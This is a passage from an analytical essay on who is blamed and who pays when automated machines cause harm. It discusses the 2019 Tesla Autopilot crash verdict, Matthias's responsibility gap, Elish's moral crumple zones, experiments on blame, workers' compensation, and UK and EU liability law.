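Managers can break rules as well. After the 2016 death in the Alabama robot cell, OSHA cited the employer for 51 violations and classed 48 of them as wilful, meaning it believed the company had knowingly disregarded the law or been plainly indifferent to safety. A judge upheld most of the citations in 2023 (U.S. Department of Labor, 2023). The term "human error" would fit this case only if it included the errors of people who were nowhere near the robot.

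The injury records make the narrower reading more likely, because a claim of one to three sentences describes what the injured person did last and rarely mentions a decision an integrator made years earlier. Sanders and colleagues want more detailed and structured accounts, and Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number. It would help at least as much to record which mode the robot was in, what the person was trying to fix and who could restart the machine.

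## Who is blamed and who pays

Accident records that describe only the injured person's last action can also affect who gets the blame. After an accident, people want to know what caused it, who was at fault and who must compensate the victims, and each question can have a different answer. In a case over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, a jury found the driver two thirds at fault but ordered the carmaker, Tesla, to pay $243 million.

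### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's level 2 system, to drive a Model S along a mostly unlit two-lane road near Key Largo. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes what happened next.

Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on this kind of road. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator, which raised the speed to 62 mph (28 m/s) while Autopilot kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or apply its emergency brakes.

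About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot switched itself off and displayed a visual alert. At 62 mph, the car would cover 46 m in that time but need 48 m to stop, even if it braked hard, at 8 m/s², from the first instant. It ran through a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

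McGee admitted that he had not been looking. The junction would have been in clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed. He knew that watching for stop signs was his job, though he also testified that he expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car.

Tesla's part in the crash began months earlier. In three months of owning the car, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car turned off Autopilot because he wasn't paying attention. He often got it back by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. The owner's manual reserved automatic steering for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it on Card Sound Road.

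All of these were causes of the death. The couple's standing beside the Tahoe was also a cause, but nobody would blame them for it. Moral blame depends on what people knew and could have done, so it falls on McGee for looking away and arguably on the people at Tesla who knew about such misuse and left the system available. Legal liability depends on further conditions, which a court had to apply.

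### The verdict and the appeal

McGee settled separately with Benavides's family and Angulo, who then took Tesla to trial, claiming that the car's design was defective and its warnings inadequate. They alleged three defects: Autopilot could be used on roads it was not designed for, it monitored drivers by checking for hands on the wheel instead of using a camera, and it braked only for obstacles in its own lane.

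In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. Drivers had won little sympathy with similar claims against Tesla before, but Benavides and Angulo had never agreed to supervise the car. Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

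In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the amounts Tesla must pay. The total losses in the table are calculated from Tesla's 33% share.

| | Total loss | Tesla must pay |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
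| Punitive damages | – | $200 million |
| **Total** | **About $129 million** | **$242.6 million** |

Tesla owes compensation only for its third of the fault. The punitive damages, which make up 82% of what it owes, punish its own conduct, so the jury did not split them between Tesla and the driver, McGee. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury held McGee primarily responsible. That objection is weak by itself, because a company can behave recklessly even if somebody else behaves worse. The better objection is that Florida law requires clear and convincing evidence of a disregard for life comparable to manslaughter, which is much more than proof of a design defect.

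In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal court for the Eleventh Circuit. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want that court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million if it were based on Tesla's share of the compensation, but $387 million if it were based on the full amount, which would leave the punitive damages unchanged. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, so Tesla may still pay much less, or nothing.

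### Whether the split was fair

The link between the alleged defects and the crash is the weakest part of the case against Tesla. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without using Autopilot. But one of the experts, Mary Cummings, thought the restrictions Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have suspended McGee's access to Autopilot before the crash.

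The claims about the three alleged defects also differ in strength. Braking for objects outside the lane involves a trade-off, because false alarms could make a car brake in front of traffic, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) points out. The claim that Autopilot should have been restricted to suitable roads seems much easier to defend. The car had already limited its speed to 45 mph because it was not on a highway, so it could evidently distinguish highways from other roads.

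The Chamber also calls such verdicts an "innovation tax" that will lead companies to abandon safety features. This concern is serious when a company is held liable merely for offering a feature that somebody misuses, but less persuasive when the company is accused of ignoring 23 warnings about one customer.

Both sides accepted that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash. Tesla's opportunity to prevent it came in the preceding three months. Under the consistency rule, both should therefore bear some of the responsibility, but the rule cannot be used to determine that Tesla's share should be 33% rather than 20% or 50%.

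### The responsibility gap

McGee could at least have prevented the crash. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues in five steps that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for the harm it does.

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives.
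2. Ordinary machines meet this condition. The manual tells the operator how the machine will behave, so the operator answers for what it does within that specification and the manufacturer answers for departures from it.
3. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules, and some mistakes are an unavoidable part of learning by trial and error. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
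4. People often cannot supervise the machine either, because it has better information than they do or works too fast.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions to be fairly responsible for them.

Matthias describes a lift that learns traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making the executive miss a meeting, which is expensive. Matthias also describes a robot dog that learns galloping saves battery power, then runs into a child. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

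The step from the third premise to the conclusion is doubtful. Suppose the gripper at the bench learns from each handover when to let go, and one day it drops a housing on the worker's foot. The integrator could not have predicted that release, but chose to let the gripper keep learning, knew it would make mistakes, and could have added a fixed rule that it never opens while carrying more than a tenth of the housing's weight. Control over the risk seems enough for responsibility, even without control over each movement. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

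The philosopher Daniel Tigard raised a more general objection in 2021, arguing that no such gap exists because people have several ways of holding each other responsible. They can demand an explanation or an improvement from someone who did not fully control the outcome. This seems right about everyday practice, but it does not show that punishing that person would be fair.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in the same year that there are four responsibility gaps with different causes. The examples apply these four gaps to the gripper.

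| Gap | What is missing | After the gripper drops the housing |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain and reflect on what they did | The engineers cannot say why the gripper opened |
| Public accountability | An explanation that the public can demand from an institution | An inspectorate approved the gripper but cannot justify its decision |
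| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and can fulfil them beforehand | Nobody knew that they had to check what the gripper had learned |

Matthias's argument mainly concerns the first gap, which is probably the least worrying of the four, because accidents without a culprit are common and compensation does not require one. Closing the last gap is the most useful for preventing accidents, and an employer can do this by naming someone to review the gripper's behaviour every week and giving them enough time and training.

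### The moral crumple zone

The opposite worry is that people find someone to blame too easily. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, the part that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation rather than the person.

1. In a complex automated system, designers, managers and regulators share control with the operator.
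2. The operator has to step in when something goes wrong, often with poor information and little time.
3. After an accident, the operator's actions are easy to see, while the decisions that shaped them are remote.
4. Official rules reinforce this impression. US aviation rules make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computers do.
5. Blame therefore tends to fall on an operator who had only limited control.

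Elish's main industrial example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and operators shut off the backup pumps because they thought there was too much water. Managers had also tolerated a filter problem for weeks. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it "primarily on human error" in a headline.

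Air France 447 is the other detailed case. In 1986, an aviation expert told a newspaper that an earlier Airbus with similar controls would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". After the 2009 crash, American news reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand the situation and mentioned the faulty speed probes much later in the story.

Two selected accidents illustrate this pattern but don't show how common it is. Elish also describes a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation had pointed to the manufacturer.

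It can also be hard to tell a scapegoat from someone who was really at fault. Prosecutors in the Tempe crash charged the car's operator and not Uber, which fits Elish's argument, but the operator had been streaming a television show. The argument is strongest where the operator did what could reasonably be expected and was still blamed. Elish is also writing about how the American public perceives blame. A court can reach a different result, as in the Florida verdict, under which the manufacturer owes most of the money.

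The two arguments are compatible, because Matthias is concerned with who deserves blame and Elish with who receives it. If nobody clearly deserves blame, the nearest person is even easier to blame.

### How people divide blame in experiments

Edmond Awad and colleagues tested this tendency in 2020 by asking people to judge hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. In some cases, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene, so both made a mistake. In others, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver steered into the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver made a mistake.

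When only one driver made a mistake, participants gave that driver more of the blame, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The experiment also included cars with two human drivers and cars with two machines, which helps separate the effect of being a machine from the effect of being the backup. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automation and that legislators should set safety standards instead.

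Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022) asked whether people take the driver's reduced ability into account when assigning blame. Participants recognised that automation made it harder for the driver to avoid the crash but still blamed the driver most. This is the clearest evidence that public judgements can break the consistency rule, because participants held the driver responsible despite noticing the reduced ability.

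In other experiments, people put more blame on the machine or its makers. Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022) ran four experiments with 1,045 participants, who read about equivalent crashes caused by either the human or the automation in a partly automated car. When the automation caused the crash, participants judged it more harshly, blamed the automation and its makers more than they would a human, and wanted higher compensation for the victim. In three experiments with 5,484 participants, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that people held makers of automated cars more liable than human drivers even when the automated car was not at fault. Participants seemed to find it easier to imagine how the automated car might have avoided the crash.

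These results conflict less than they seem to, because Awad found the reduction in blame when both parties made mistakes, while Liu and Du compared crashes with a single cause. When a supervised machine causes an accident, usually both parties have made mistakes, because a person was supposed to catch the machine's error. The manufacturer of a self-driving car has no such person to share the blame with, so people may judge it more harshly.

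All of these participants read short stories, whereas jurors hear weeks of evidence and receive instructions on the law. The jury assigned McGee 67% of the blame, which fits Awad's finding, but $200 million in punitive damages is not lenient. One verdict cannot show whether juries treat automation too gently, and many other cases settle before reaching a jury. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement before losing this trial. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company settled a suit over a 2023 crash in which a car using Autopilot hit a parked fire truck. Such settlements compensate families, but the public may never learn what went wrong.

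### Workers' compensation

Legislators can reduce the influence of blame by deciding in advance who pays. If someone is injured at work in the United States, **workers' compensation** pays for their medical treatment and part of their lost wages, no matter who was at fault. In return, the worker usually cannot sue the employer, except in narrow cases such as deliberate harm.

Suppose the arm breaks the hand of a worker who earns $1,200 a week and cannot work for 15 weeks. Many states pay about two thirds of previous wages, so the worker would receive $12,000 of the lost $18,000 and nothing for pain. Nobody has to decide whether the worker reached in too early. This fits the consistency rule well, because the worker does not lose treatment over a moment's inattention.

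The worker may still sue other companies, such as the robot's manufacturer or integrator, for the remaining wages and damages for pain. This is why the families in the Ford storage robot and Holbrook cases sued the companies that built the systems. The employer's insurer can usually recover its payments from what the worker wins.

This arrangement can direct claims at the wrong company. If the employer fitted the steel jaws that cut the worker's hand, it had the authority and the opportunity to prevent the injury, but the worker can sue only the companies that supplied the equipment. States differ on whether the employer's fault reduces what a manufacturer must pay. Where it does, the worker may bear the difference. Higher insurance premiums after an accident give employers some reason to take care, though a small employer's premium may barely change after a single injury.

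### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the person in the driving seat immunity from prosecution for how an authorised car behaves while driving itself. If the car runs a red light, that person commits no offence. Instead, a company must answer to the regulator for the car's behaviour, and the Act calls this company the "authorised self-driving entity". The person keeps duties that the car cannot perform, such as arranging insurance.

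The immunity ends if the car requests a takeover and the time allowed for the handover runs out. The Act also requires the car to remain safe if nobody responds. These provisions fit the consistency rule much better than making the driver responsible as soon as the warning sounds. But a driver can touch the wheel well before understanding the situation, so the fairness of the handover rule depends on how much time regulators require.

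An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then claim against whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. The insurer therefore takes on any dispute with a large company over a software defect, so the victim doesn't have to prove one. If the insurer cannot recover the money, motorists pay for it through their premiums.

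The Act would not have protected McGee, because a car that needs a person to monitor it does not count as self-driving. It also has rules against marketing that could confuse drivers about whether a car can drive itself, which addresses one of the complaints about Autopilot. The government aims to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet applied the immunity.

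### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive. Under both, the injured person must prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the legal text, states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. Legally, that answers much of Matthias's worry. The child injured by the robot dog could claim for a defect even if nobody could have predicted the gallop, but the executive in the lift could not claim because the directive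 does not cover purely financial losses.

Most victims may be unable to prove a defect inside a neural network. If a victim's claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A court can also presume a defect or causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

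Unlike Florida law, the directive also bars a manufacturer from reducing what it owes the victim when another person's mistake contributed to the harm, although the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from that person. Had this rule applied to the Florida jury's findings, Tesla would have owed the victims the full $129 million in compensation instead of $42.6 million. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, and European courts usually award far less for similar injuries, so Tesla would probably have owed much less in practice.

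A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as its manufacturer. An employer who fits dangerous steel jaws to a machine could therefore count as the manufacturer, but national workers' compensation rules may still prevent its own employees from suing it.

### Which design best fits the consistency rule

| | Workers' compensation | UK Acts | EU directive |
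|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the victim | Employer or its insurer | Car's insurer | Manufacturer |
| What the victim must show | The injury came from work | The car was driving itself and caused the accident | A defect caused the harm |
| Main weakness | Protects an employer who was at fault | Does not cover supervised cars | Disputes over defects can be slow and expensive |

The UK design is the best fit for the cases it covers, because responsibility moves to the company when the driving does. It also separates payment from blame, so an insurer can compensate a victim at once, without admitting fault, while others investigate the cause. The drawback is that the design depends heavily on regulators, who have to authorise the cars, set the handover times and establish from the data who was driving.

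The same immunity would be hard to extend to supervised cars. If McGee could not have been prosecuted or sued, he would have had even less reason to leave his phone on the floor. A more suitable approach would keep drivers liable for what they can control, such as using a phone. An insurer would pay injured bystanders in full, then claim the money back from the driver and the manufacturer. Premiums would probably rise, but a bystander's treatment would no longer depend on years of litigation about Autopilot.

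At the bench, workers' compensation already provides the quick payment, but it doesn't make the employer bear the cost of its own decisions. Allowing manufacturers to recover a share from an employer who changed the gripper would shift more of the cost to the party that made that decision, without requiring the worker to sue anyone. Employers would object that they accepted no-fault payments in exchange for protection from such claims, and small employers would need insurance against them.
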